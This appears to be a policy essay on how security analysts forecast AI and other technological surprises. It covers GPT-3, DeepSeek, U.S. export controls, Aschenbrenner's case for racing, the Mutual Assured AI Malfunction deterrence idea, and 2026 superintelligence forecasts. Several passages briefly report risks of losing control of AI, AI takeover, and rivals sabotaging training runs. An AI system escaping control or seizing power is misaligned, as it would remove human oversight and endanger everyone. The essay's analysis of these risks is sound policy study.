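| New science | Penicillin | Expert panels |
| Early arrival | The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 | Forecasting tournaments |
| An unintended use | Hobby drones in war | War games and prototypes |
| Unexpectedly wide adoption | Facebook | Data on users and sales |
| Delayed side effects | The printing press | Long-term scenarios |
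| Combined effects of several technologies | The internet with computers and smartphones | Panels from several fields |

The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb at least five years earlier than American intelligence had expected. But Langan Riekhof and Lin think that failing to predict a breakthrough may now be less dangerous than failing to foresee how people will use it.

Their main example is DeepSeek, whose R1 model shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who could follow the company's progress in its papers and products. Officials had not talked to those researchers often enough. They had also assumed that a developer without the best chips could not compete, but Chinese engineers wrote software that got more out of the chips they had. On this account, the warning existed but did not reach the people who needed it, much as happened with Kott's drone forecast.

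The definition has a weakness, which Langan Riekhof and Lin partly concede. If a surprise is strategic only when it requires a major response, policymakers have some discretion over what counts. A government can turn a minor development into a strategic surprise by panicking, or avoid admitting to a strategic surprise by ignoring a major development. Researchers studying past cases would do better to judge a development's effect on planning assumptions separately from the government's reaction.

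The National Academies use an older Defense Intelligence Agency scheme that divides surprise into four types: a scientific breakthrough, the revelation of a secret advance, unexpectedly fast progress, and a new use for existing technology. Their example of the last type is Germany's invasion of France in 1940. The Germans did not yet have their famous heavy tanks, but they concentrated the tanks they had and supported them with infantry and aircraft.

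The Defense Intelligence Agency's types suit an army that fears a new weapon. They leave out three of Hoover's categories: wide adoption, delayed side effects and combined effects. Those are the surprises we would most expect from foundation models, because these models spread through civilian products and work together with other software. A warning office that uses only the agency's types might notice a new Chinese missile sooner than a change in how Chinese ministries work.

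Both studies accept that some surprises will happen anyway. Langan Riekhof and Lin want governments to rehearse their responses and appoint an official contrarian to argue for preparing for events that seem unlikely. After a failure, they also want reviewers to examine why leaders ignored warnings, since leaders can otherwise blame the people who were supposed to warn them. The National Academies want the Army to track promising ideas so that leaders consider them early enough to affect the budget.

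### Excessive optimism

The National Academies argue that a missed innovation is more likely to harm national security than a failed one. That is a reason to fund many possibilities, but Lin, who also co-wrote the Hoover framework, describes two expensive failures. The US Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on the rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force. Officials called it revolutionary, but its barrel wore out quickly and it needed more electricity than ships could easily supply. The Navy cancelled it in 2021. The Army spent at least $19 billion on Future Combat Systems, a planned network of vehicles, robots and sensors, before cancelling it.

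Lin attributes such optimism partly to psychology. People tend to ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they don't. Institutions make the problem worse. Programme managers compete for money and have little reason to be frank about faults, and the military's "can-do" culture discourages doubt. Expert panels, budgets and official lists all depend on people who face these pressures.

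Two of Lin's other examples, hypersonic and directed-energy weapons, are on the Pentagon's new list of six. Russia has used hypersonic missiles in Ukraine, but Ukraine has intercepted many of them, and Lin writes that the others have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles. When he wrote in 2026, the United States had no directed-energy weapon in full operational service. Israel announced in 2025 that its lasers had shot down Hezbollah drones, so Lin goes too far when he writes that no country has documented a battlefield kill with a laser.

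These cases don't show how often the Pentagon is too optimistic, because Lin selected technologies that had attracted grand claims. He also describes the opposite mistake. In 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system GPS because its military users had not formally established that they needed it. Lin reconciles the two mistakes with *Amara's law*, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

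Amara's law fits GPS well, but it is hard to apply. It doesn't specify how long the short run lasts, and it doesn't fit the rail gun, which has had no long-run success. Recent AI forecasts don't fit it either, because most people underestimated progress over only 18 months. But those forecasts were mainly about test scores and revenue, so people may still be overestimating how soon the same models will change armies.

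Lin's remedies don't depend on the law. He recommends independent technical reviews, funding in stages, and decision points at which a programme must show results or stop. For cheap systems, he would let units try many small ideas and expand the ones that work. That would suit drone guidance and office software, but it would help less with training a frontier model, because even one attempt is very expensive.

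### What would each method have shown about GPT-3?

OpenAI published its GPT-3 model in May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT. Suppose an analyst had used every method in mid-2020.

| Method | Probable result in mid-2020 |
|---|---|
| Official lists | Nothing, as the first White House list came out in October and named AI only in general |
| Expert panels and horizon scanning | An impressive demonstration whose importance experts disputed |
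| Papers | Rapid growth in research on language models, but few citations yet for GPT-3 |
| Patents | Nothing, because of the publication delay |
| Military budgets and contracts | Nothing |
| Private investment | Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI and a supercomputer to go with it |
| Forecasting tournaments | Little, unless someone had already asked about language models |
| War games | Nothing, unless a designer had invented such a model for the game |
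| Direct tests | A large improvement on tasks for which nobody had specially trained the model |

Governments would have learned the most from GPT-3's test results. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model a few examples of a task in its prompt, without fine-tuning it. The full model, with 175 billion parameters, added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers about 80% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters was right about half the time on two-digit sums and less than 10% of the time on three-digit sums. People trying to tell the full model's short news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, hardly better than chance.

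OpenAI's larger model did much better on many tasks with the same training method. That mattered more than its arithmetic, which has little military value in itself because a pocket calculator does it better. An analyst could reasonably have concluded that still larger models would gain further abilities, and that a company with enough compute could build them. The investment data would have supported this, since Microsoft announced in May 2020 that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs.

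But the same data contained other signals that were at least as strong. Waymo, the driverless-car company, had raised $3 billion from investors by May 2020, three times Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. An analyst who ranked technologies by private investment would have put driverless taxis first. GPT-3 also made many silly mistakes, and in July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the hype about it was "way too much".

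In mid-2020, the evidence justified closer attention to large language models, but not confidence that they would matter more than other technologies. An analyst could have tracked them at little expense by testing each new model on the same tasks and recording how scores changed with model size. Most of the methods governments use for large decisions, including official lists, military budgets and war games, would not have helped.

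### How weights decide a ranking

After gathering evidence, analysts often score each technology on several criteria and calculate a weighted average. The invented scores below run from 0 to 10 and cover three of the criteria of strategic importance.

| | Near-term battlefield effect | Breadth of uses | Scarcity of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drone guidance** | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| **Frontier models** | 5 | 9 | 8 |

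Let *w* be the weight on battlefield effect, with the other two criteria sharing the remainder equally. Drone guidance then scores 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + 6*w*. Frontier models average 8.5 on the other two criteria, so they score 5*w* + 8.5(1 − *w*), or 8.5 − 3.5*w*. The totals are equal when 9.5*w* = 6.5, so drone guidance ranks first only if battlefield effect carries more than about 68% of the weight.

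| Weight on battlefield effect | Drone guidance | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| 68% | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 5.7 |

With these scores, frontier models rank first under most weights, but analysts should be cautious about that result because it depends on the scores. If a sceptic gives frontier models 3 for battlefield effect instead of 5, because Claude's contribution in Iran is so uncertain, the threshold falls from 68% to 57%.

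The choice of criteria can matter even more. An analyst might leave out scarcity because it helps a state keep an advantage but doesn't make the advantage larger. That raises the threshold only slightly, to 70%. Keeping scarcity and adding speed, with scores of 9 for drone guidance and 4 for frontier models, lowers the threshold to 47%, so drone guidance would come first for anyone who gave battlefield effect half the weight.

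Analysts should therefore publish their scores and weights separately, and state which changes would reverse the ranking. A Ukrainian commander could sensibly put 80% of the weight on near-term effect, while a ministry planning for 2040 might put 20% on it. They could accept every score in the table and still rank the two technologies differently. An official who requires results within 36 months also gives the near term a heavy weight, even without stating a number.

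## Did analysts underweight foundation models before 2023?

GPT-3's test results were public in May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT made language models famous. The charge that security analysts underweighted such models can mean at least three things. One is that analysts paid the models too little attention given what the models later did. This standard is hard on people who reasoned well but were unlucky, like someone who bets that a coin won't land heads five times in a row and loses. A fairer charge is that analysts paid too little attention given the evidence they had.

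The remaining version concerns the cost of preparing. Let *p* be the probability that a technology becomes important, *L* the loss a government avoids by being ready for it, and *C* the cost of getting ready. Preparing is worthwhile if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If, for illustration, a $10 million team of testers could save a government $2 billion, the team is worth its cost at any probability above 0.5%. An analyst could rightly have thought in 2018 that language models were unlikely to become important and still have been wrong to ignore them. But the same reasoning applies to every other unlikely technology, and preparing for 200 of them at $10 million each would itself cost $2 billion.

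### What analysts expected in 2017 and 2018

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The office had found that intelligent machines worked reasonably well in structured settings but coped badly with open and uncertain ones, and it thought that more robust machines would need a science of general intelligence. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), JASON found that AI was advancing quickly but one domain at a time, with no sign of a matching revolution in AGI. It called AGI "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to the Pentagon and recommended only a modest research programme in it.

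JASON did notice two things that later mattered a great deal. It pointed out that the Pentagon could take a trained image-recognition network that developers had already published and retrain only its top few layers on military pictures. Foundation models save work in the same way. JASON also found that only large organisations with big datasets and "large farms of GPUs" could do much of the most advanced research. But it applied the first point only to images, and it thought that networks would need examples labelled by people except in special cases. Language models don't need those labels because they learn by predicting the next word, which is already there in ordinary text.

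The advice on AGI was probably still sound. The researchers who briefed JASON on general intelligence included advocates of cognitive architectures, which are systems meant to reproduce how human thought is organised. A bigger AGI budget in 2017 might well have gone to that work and done nothing for language models.

Michael Horowitz made a similar choice a year later. He limited *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* to narrow AI, meaning algorithms that could only ever do one task. He thought these were the most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades. Experts disagreed about whether AI that surpassed humans was fairly near or centuries away, so he focused on what the next generation would probably see.

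As evidence of the disagreement, Horowitz wrote that only half of AI researchers expected a machine to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049, and that about three-quarters thought it could take until 2090. He slightly misdescribed his source, a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. The survey pooled researchers' probabilities, so 2049 was the year by which their combined estimate reached 50%, not the year by which half of them expected it to happen. The survey's forecast for high-school essays is more useful. Researchers gave even odds that AI would write good ones by 2026, well inside Horowitz's two decades, and language models did so about three years early.

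Horowitz's forecast has held up better than its critics might expect. Ukraine's guided drones run on narrow AI. He also foresaw software that would help commanders manage a battle, though he expected it to consist of layers of narrow algorithms. The Maven system that the United States used against Iran in 2026 was partly built that way, but it also included a language model.

The Pentagon approved a classified AI strategy in June 2018 and released an unclassified summary the following February, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). In the *Summary of the 2018 Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, officials expected AI to affect every part of the department, including analysing imagery, suggesting courses of action to commanders, warning pilots and drivers of hidden dangers, predicting when parts would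 fail, and streamlining office work. Hoadley and Lucas (2018) had listed much the same range of uses in the Congressional Research Service report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*: intelligence, logistics, cyberspace, command and control, and autonomous vehicles.

These lists cover most of what the Pentagon now does with language models, but a reader would naturally picture a separate system for each task. The Pentagon also expected the most transformative uses to come from troops experimenting at the "forward edge", far from central laboratories. That describes Ukraine's drone units rather well. The breakthrough in foundation models, though, came from a few central laboratories, and users in the field then found uses for it.

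### The commission that noticed GPT-3

In 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. When the commission published its final report in March 2021, it had much better evidence than JASON or Horowitz had. In *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, an opening part of that report, the commissioners wrote that five years earlier "few would have predicted" the recent breakthroughs in language. They meant programs whose text was almost indistinguishable from human prose, and cited OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

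The commissioners seem to have regarded GPT-3 as a better writing machine rather than a new kind of system. In a footnote two paragraphs before they discussed it, they listed the limitations of the machine learning of the day: developers trained it for narrow tasks, it generalised badly to related ones, and it needed large amounts of labelled data. That fairly described most systems in use in 2021, but GPT-3 was evidence against each limitation as a general rule. OpenAI had trained it on unlabelled text, and it could attempt arithmetic, translation and many other tasks.

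Autonomous weapons had a chapter to themselves, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commissioners made four judgments in it:

- Forces can use properly tested autonomous weapons lawfully if a human commander or operator authorises their use.
- The Pentagon's existing procedures can ensure that American systems are safe and reliable.
- There is little evidence that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
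- The United States should not support a global ban.

They also recommended a public commitment that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, talks with Russia and China about AI in a crisis, standards agreed with allies, and research on verifying arms control and preventing proliferation. No chapter title mentions language models or general models.

The commission's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) has a nine-page chapter on autonomous weapons and a five-page chapter on national intelligence. Yet the commissioners wrote in the same draft that there might be no national security function better suited to AI than intelligence. Language models now do much of the work they had in mind, such as sifting documents and translating. Page counts are a crude measure, since a legal controversy takes longer to explain than an uncontroversial recommendation, but the commissioners still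 gave more space to the controversy than to the use they rated highest.

They were also confident that they could see what was coming. "The AI revolution is not a strategic surprise," they wrote in the draft, because people could anticipate how research would turn into applications before facing AI's full consequences for national security. Eleven pages later, they remarked that few would have predicted the advances in language. It is hard to believe both claims, because if the field had just surprised nearly everyone, it could presumably do so again.

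In an article circulated as a draft in 2021 and published in February 2023, Ding and Dafoe complained that debate about AI and military power focused on the narrow effects of specific applications, such as autonomous weapons, and rarely considered what AI might do for industrial productivity. Their complaint only partly overlaps with the charge that analysts underweighted foundation models, because Ding and Dafoe treat AI as a single technology. An analyst could have followed all their advice without foreseeing that one model would write code, summarise intelligence and answer the public's questions.

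The complaint is also only partly fair to the commission. Eight of its 16 chapters concern the wider competition in technology, including talent, innovation and patents. The commissioners applied Thomas Edison's description of electricity, the "field of fields", to AI. In their chapter on microelectronics, they urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. They understood that AI was a general-purpose technology, but like JASON and Horowitz, they missed that a single AI system could handle many different tasks.

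### Analysts who followed the computing power

Some analysts did better. In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote that machine-learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data. Algorithms, data and compute make up the *AI triad*. Buchanan separated the three because each calls for different policies. A government that thinks algorithms matter most should compete for talented researchers, for instance through immigration. One that puts data first should collect it and let its agencies share it. One that puts compute first should worry about who can buy or make advanced chips.

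To show why compute mattered, Buchanan cited OpenAI's calculation that the computing power behind the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling every three to four months. He applied the triad to machine learning of every kind, and nobody could have predicted chatbots from it alone. But an analyst who used it would have watched compute, the fastest-growing input, which turned out to be a large part of what made GPT-3 better than earlier models.

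In May 2021 Buchanan and three colleagues published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a study of whether GPT-3 could write disinformation. OpenAI had given them access to the model, and they tried it on six tasks, from producing many short messages on one theme to rewriting news stories with a slant. GPT-3 worked best when a person chose among its outputs. In one experiment, the share of people who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected. The study covered only disinformation and had little bearing on intelligence work, hacking or logistics. Still, at least one group of security analysts had tested a large language model themselves 18 months before ChatGPT was released.

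The most important counter-evidence is the export controls that the US Department of Commerce imposed on China on October 7, 2022, 54 days before ChatGPT's release. They restricted exports of advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips, and limited what Americans could do to help Chinese factories produce such chips. By then, several researchers from the Georgetown centre, including Buchanan, had joined the Biden administration.

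The rule covered a chip if it met two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, scored 312 × 16, or 4,992. The second threshold was exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, which the A100 just reached. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card met the first threshold but not the second, so it remained legal to export for another year.

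The officials who wrote the rule evidently set the second threshold with big clusters in mind, and therefore big training runs or supercomputer simulations. A chip working alone rarely needs such fast connections. Developers need them when they split a large model across hundreds or thousands of chips, which must constantly pass results to one another.

Their published reasons were mostly military. The Department of Commerce said that China used such chips to develop advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and logistics, to improve autonomous systems and to abuse human rights. Its announcement didn't mention language models. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had explained the broader aim. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now had to keep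 "as large of a lead as possible". This went further than the goal the commission had set 18 months earlier.

The controls do not prove that officials foresaw ChatGPT, because compute would be valuable whether the next important system was a chatbot, a drone swarm or a weapons simulation. Officials could control it without knowing which would come. Judged by its preparations, the American government gave foundation models more weight in 2022 than the commission's treatment of GPT-3 would suggest, though largely without naming them.

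### How much of the charge is hindsight?

A good part of the answer is in the dates.

| Assessment | When it appeared | What analysts could know about language models |
|---|---|---|
| JASON | January 2017 | Google had not yet published the transformer |
| Horowitz | May 2018 | OpenAI published its first GPT model a month later |
| Pentagon strategy | June 2018, with a summary on February 12, 2019 | OpenAI announced GPT-2 two days after the summary |
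| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | March 2021 | GPT-3 had been public for nine months |

The criticism that JASON and Horowitz underweighted foundation models relies almost entirely on hindsight. They could have been less sure that progress would stay narrow, though Horowitz did warn that it was often too soon to tell which methods would produce which abilities. But it would be unfair to expect them to describe a kind of model that did not exist. The Pentagon's strategy is a borderline case. The Pentagon had little evidence to work with, but it was planning for years ahead, and the public summary included no provision for a sudden change in the technology itself, though the classified version may have.

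The charge is strongest against the commission, which had read about GPT-3, but in early 2021 few people outside OpenAI's circle of testers had used the model, and other technologies looked at least as promising. In 2017 JASON had called self-driving vehicles practical and thought policy was holding them back more than technology was. Looking only for neglected technologies that succeeded would miss errors like this one, in which advisers gave a specialised use of AI too much credit too soon. The commission still deserves modest blame for not recommending that the government test each new large model, which would have cost very little beside the billions it wanted for research and chips. It also could have noticed that GPT-3 contradicted the commission's own footnote.

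Judging the analysts by results is hard because the results are still coming in. Specialised models have so far changed the fighting in Ukraine more than foundation models have, and Claude's contribution to the air campaign against Iran remains uncertain. The clearest sign that foundation models deserved more weight comes from hacking, where models went from assisting people to breaking into a hardened network unaided. Someone judging at the end of 2023 might have concluded that analysts had given foundation models about the right weight.

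### Why did general models get so little attention?

The best-supported explanation is that analysts extrapolated from past progress. Computers had beaten people at chess, then at recognising images, then at Go, each time with a system that could do nothing else. JASON gave this record as its reason for expecting little from AGI. Horowitz's main example of narrow AI was AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players.

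The terms analysts used were a related cause. JASON divided the field into AI, which did specific tasks, and AGI, which would do anything a person could. Horowitz used a continuum from AlphaGo to a superintelligence that might take over the world. He placed "transformative AI" in between, but then set the whole upper range aside. Foundation models fall between narrow AI and AGI. They are far too versatile to be narrow, but GPT-3 was nowhere near matching people at everything. An analyst who used these categories and thought AGI was remote had little reason to ask what a partly general system could do.

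Mandates also played a part, at least at the Pentagon. Its strategy made a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center responsible for "near-term execution and AI adoption" and left long-term research to other bodies, such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. An office with that job had little reason to study a promising but unreliable text generator. But mandates cannot explain JASON's view, because the Pentagon had asked it directly about general intelligence. JASON's choice of informants may have mattered more. Companies built the models that followed, but only one of the 17 people who briefed JASON, Peter Norvig of Google, came from a company. Nine came from universities and seven from government.

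Fascination with weapons may well have shaped what scholars studied, but it fits the Pentagon poorly. Ding and Dafoe observe that studies of military innovation tend to focus on the most visible part of war, the projectile or whatever else does the damage. Pentagon officials, however, gave maintenance and paperwork as examples of what they wanted from AI and did not include autonomous weapons.

Diplomacy better explains the attention that autonomous weapons received. States had been discussing them since 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence began its chapter with those talks. An American commission could hardly avoid taking a position on a proposed ban. But the nine pages on autonomous weapons don't explain why language models got so few, because the lawyers who worked on the ban would probably not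 have studied GPT-3 without it.

This evidence all comes from what analysts wrote, and people do not always know or state why they overlooked something. Georgetown's researchers offer a rough comparison, since they worked on the same problems in the same city and noticed more. They had direct access to GPT-3 and a theory that implied compute was worth watching. Either could explain the difference, or people already interested in language models may simply have chosen to work there.

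### DeepSeek as a later test

Unfamiliarity was probably not the main reason analysts underweighted foundation models, because the problem continued after ChatGPT came out. Every government had heard of these models by January 2025, but American policymakers were still shocked when DeepSeek released R1 that month. Investors were too, and on January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

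Langan Riekhof and Lin group DeepSeek with the Soviet satellite Sputnik because the surprise in both cases was who had done it, not what they had done. Americans knew in 1957 that a satellite was possible, but they did not expect a supposedly backward rival to launch one first. In 2025, DeepSeek overturned the assumption that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. The comparison slightly overstates DeepSeek's achievement, since the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, while DeepSeek quickly caught up with OpenAI, which had released a similar reasoning model four months earlier.

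The assumption had never had much support. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote in its 2021 draft that China was already America's peer in some areas of AI and could overtake it within a decade. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that decision-makers can be surprised despite a warning if it comes too early, if more urgent matters crowd it out, or if it doesn't suit their agenda. The commission's four-year-old warning about a decade-long trend could easily have come too early or been crowded out.

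Officials also misread what DeepSeek's success meant for chips. The company reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, had cost about $5.6 million. Many people took this for the whole cost of the model, though it left out research, earlier experiments and the purchase of the hardware. DeepSeek also used good chips. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China after the October 2022 controls. The H800 computed about as fast as the chip it replaced but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed, which put it under the second threshold. The United States closed this gap in October 2023, after Chinese companies had bought large numbers of H800s.

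The episode is therefore weak evidence that compute had stopped mattering. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. The episode is better evidence that officials, who by 2025 took foundation models very seriously, trusted too much in the chip embargo. DeepSeek had published V3's technical report in December 2024, including the number and type of chips used, and an official with a technical adviser could have gone through it in an afternoon.

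## Do analysts now give the largest models too much weight?

Since 2024, several critics have argued that security analysts and officials now focus so much on the largest models that they neglect how well states use AI and what smaller systems already do. Whether this criticism is fair depends partly on how much advantage a state gains from a lead in frontier models. If such a lead could decide a contest between great powers, it would be hard to give these models too much attention.

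### How much is a short lead worth?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the boldest cases for the strategic importance of the largest models in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He argues that its owner would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, and could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

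Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

His own figures provide a check on this. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the old pace, so each year of lead would be worth about ten years of earlier progress in military technology.

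| Lead in superintelligence | Equivalent lead in military technology |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 9 months | 7.5 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 years | 20 years |
| 3 years | 30 years |

A country would need a lead of two or three years in AI to match the technological gap in the Gulf War, and Chinese models are probably less than a year behind American ones. An army with technology seven years ahead of its rival's has an advantage, but not usually an overwhelming one, and it still has to manufacture the new weapons. Technology was also only part of the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that it led to such a lopsided result because Iraqi troops also made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly.

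Aschenbrenner argues separately that a lead of even a few months could matter, because if AI starts to improve itself quickly, that could be the gap between a roughly human-level system and a far superior one. Superhuman hacking could then disable a rival's forces before anyone had built a new weapon. GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins make hacking the most credible part of his case, but defenders can use the same models, and open-weight models have been catching up on hacking tasks within months.

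Others doubt that any lead would be permanent. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. A specialist in Chinese technology, writing for the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, is sceptical that AI will provide one. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the related assumption that the first country to reach AGI will win permanently.

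### Would rivals let a leader win?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that superintelligence could give one state control over all others, but they think trying to build it first would provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt led the American commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

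Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all AI research and each generation designs the next. For example, a developer might make 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person. In theory, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. They consider a case in which progress speeds up only tenfold, which leaves plenty of room for bottlenecks such as scarce chips. Even then, a decade of AI development would take only a year.

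Rivals would fear such a project because the leader might succeed and dominate them, or might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage it, perhaps by secretly spoiling training runs or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. They call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. An American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be particularly provocative because satellites could easily see its data centre.

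But satellites can't show what the chips in a data centre are doing. If the crucial advance were a better algorithm running on existing chips, a rival might learn of it too late to stop it, or might attack a harmless project by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to find out through espionage, and they consider it implausible that American companies could keep out a superpower's spies. Those spies could also steal the research, however, and the leader might then lose its advantage before it became decisive.

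### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks automated research could arrive very soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

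Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. One way to get this figure is to credit AI with 80% of a doubling (2^0.8, or about 1.74). The same calculation for the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4, so the effect could be modest or very large.

All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028.

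The 2027 date comes from several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, while extending the productivity gains that researchers report gives mid-2028. The full model, which also includes the effect of automation on itself, gives February 2027 when constrained to match the 1.7 figure. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on what people at one or more AI companies report, and an error in either source would affect several of them at once.

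The group's record suggests treating its forecasts with caution but not dismissing them. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, initially predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and admitted that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses".

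In August, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Either their forecasting model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. They assume the model was wrong but could not establish why.

Other experts' views vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year, and that many others are sceptical. A ministry shouldn't plan on 2027, but most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, so it would be unwise to rule that year out.

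The three groups who take frontier models most seriously also draw quite different conclusions. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race, while Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to deter one another from trying to win it. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to make such systems safe and that China could probably steal the training methods, so they want developers to pause or slow down. An analyst who accepts that frontier models matter most still has to decide what to do about them.

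### Does adoption matter more than the frontier?

Michael Horowitz, who set AGI aside in his 2018 study of military power, has since argued that AGI distracts the United States. He and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University wrote *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* for *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025. According to Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025), they contrast a United States fixated on superintelligence with a China that has focused on steady progress and wide adoption, especially in robotics.

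Horowitz and Kahn doubted that AGI was near, and METR's estimate is some evidence against them. But their other claim, that a country gains little from AI it doesn't use, would hold no matter when AGI arrives.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the clearest statement of the theory behind this claim. It separates the invention of a method, its development into products, and the diffusion of those products. Narayanan gives an example of each stage in a World Bank conference talk of the same title. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and it goes further when people change how they do things, for instance by expecting software made just for them.

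Tests of models measure only the first stage. A model may pass a medical exam without being useful in a hospital, where staff also have to protect patients, satisfy regulators and change their routines. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in such high-stakes settings diffusion lags decades behind what the technology can do.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a slow start does not show that AI will behave like earlier technologies, because a technology's effects may arrive gradually at first and then speed up. The objection is logically sound, but it doesn't show that a sudden change is coming.

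The evidence from 2026 suggests that the delay depends on who has to agree to use the technology. A hospital or army must persuade many people to change, whereas a hacker needs nobody's permission. AI companies can also adopt their own tools unusually freely, because their staff understand them and few rules restrict their use. Research at these companies could therefore speed up sharply while most armies take many years to benefit. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about armies and hospitals, and the AI Futures Project could be right about AI companies.

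### When is a model good enough?

In *From Data to Victory* (2026), Robert Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, apply the argument about adoption to war. They want the Pentagon to pursue "analytic superiority", which means gaining an advantage in collecting data, building models from it and using them, while hindering an enemy's attempts to do the same.

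One of their examples is British air defence in the Second World War. Radar could detect German bombers, but controllers still had to direct fighters to them. They plotted the course with a geometric rule, the Tizzy angle, which saved several minutes and raised the interception rate to about 90% when they knew a bomber's altitude. The rule was simple, but it was part of a system that made good use of radar.

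Grossman and Goldman write that a working model in service "always" beats a better one still in the laboratory. That depends on the task. For many tasks, the benefit of a model is roughly its quality multiplied by the share of staff who use it well. An old model with a quality of 1 that reaches 60% of staff therefore provides more benefit (1 × 0.6 = 0.6) than a new one that is 20% better but reaches only 30% (1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36).

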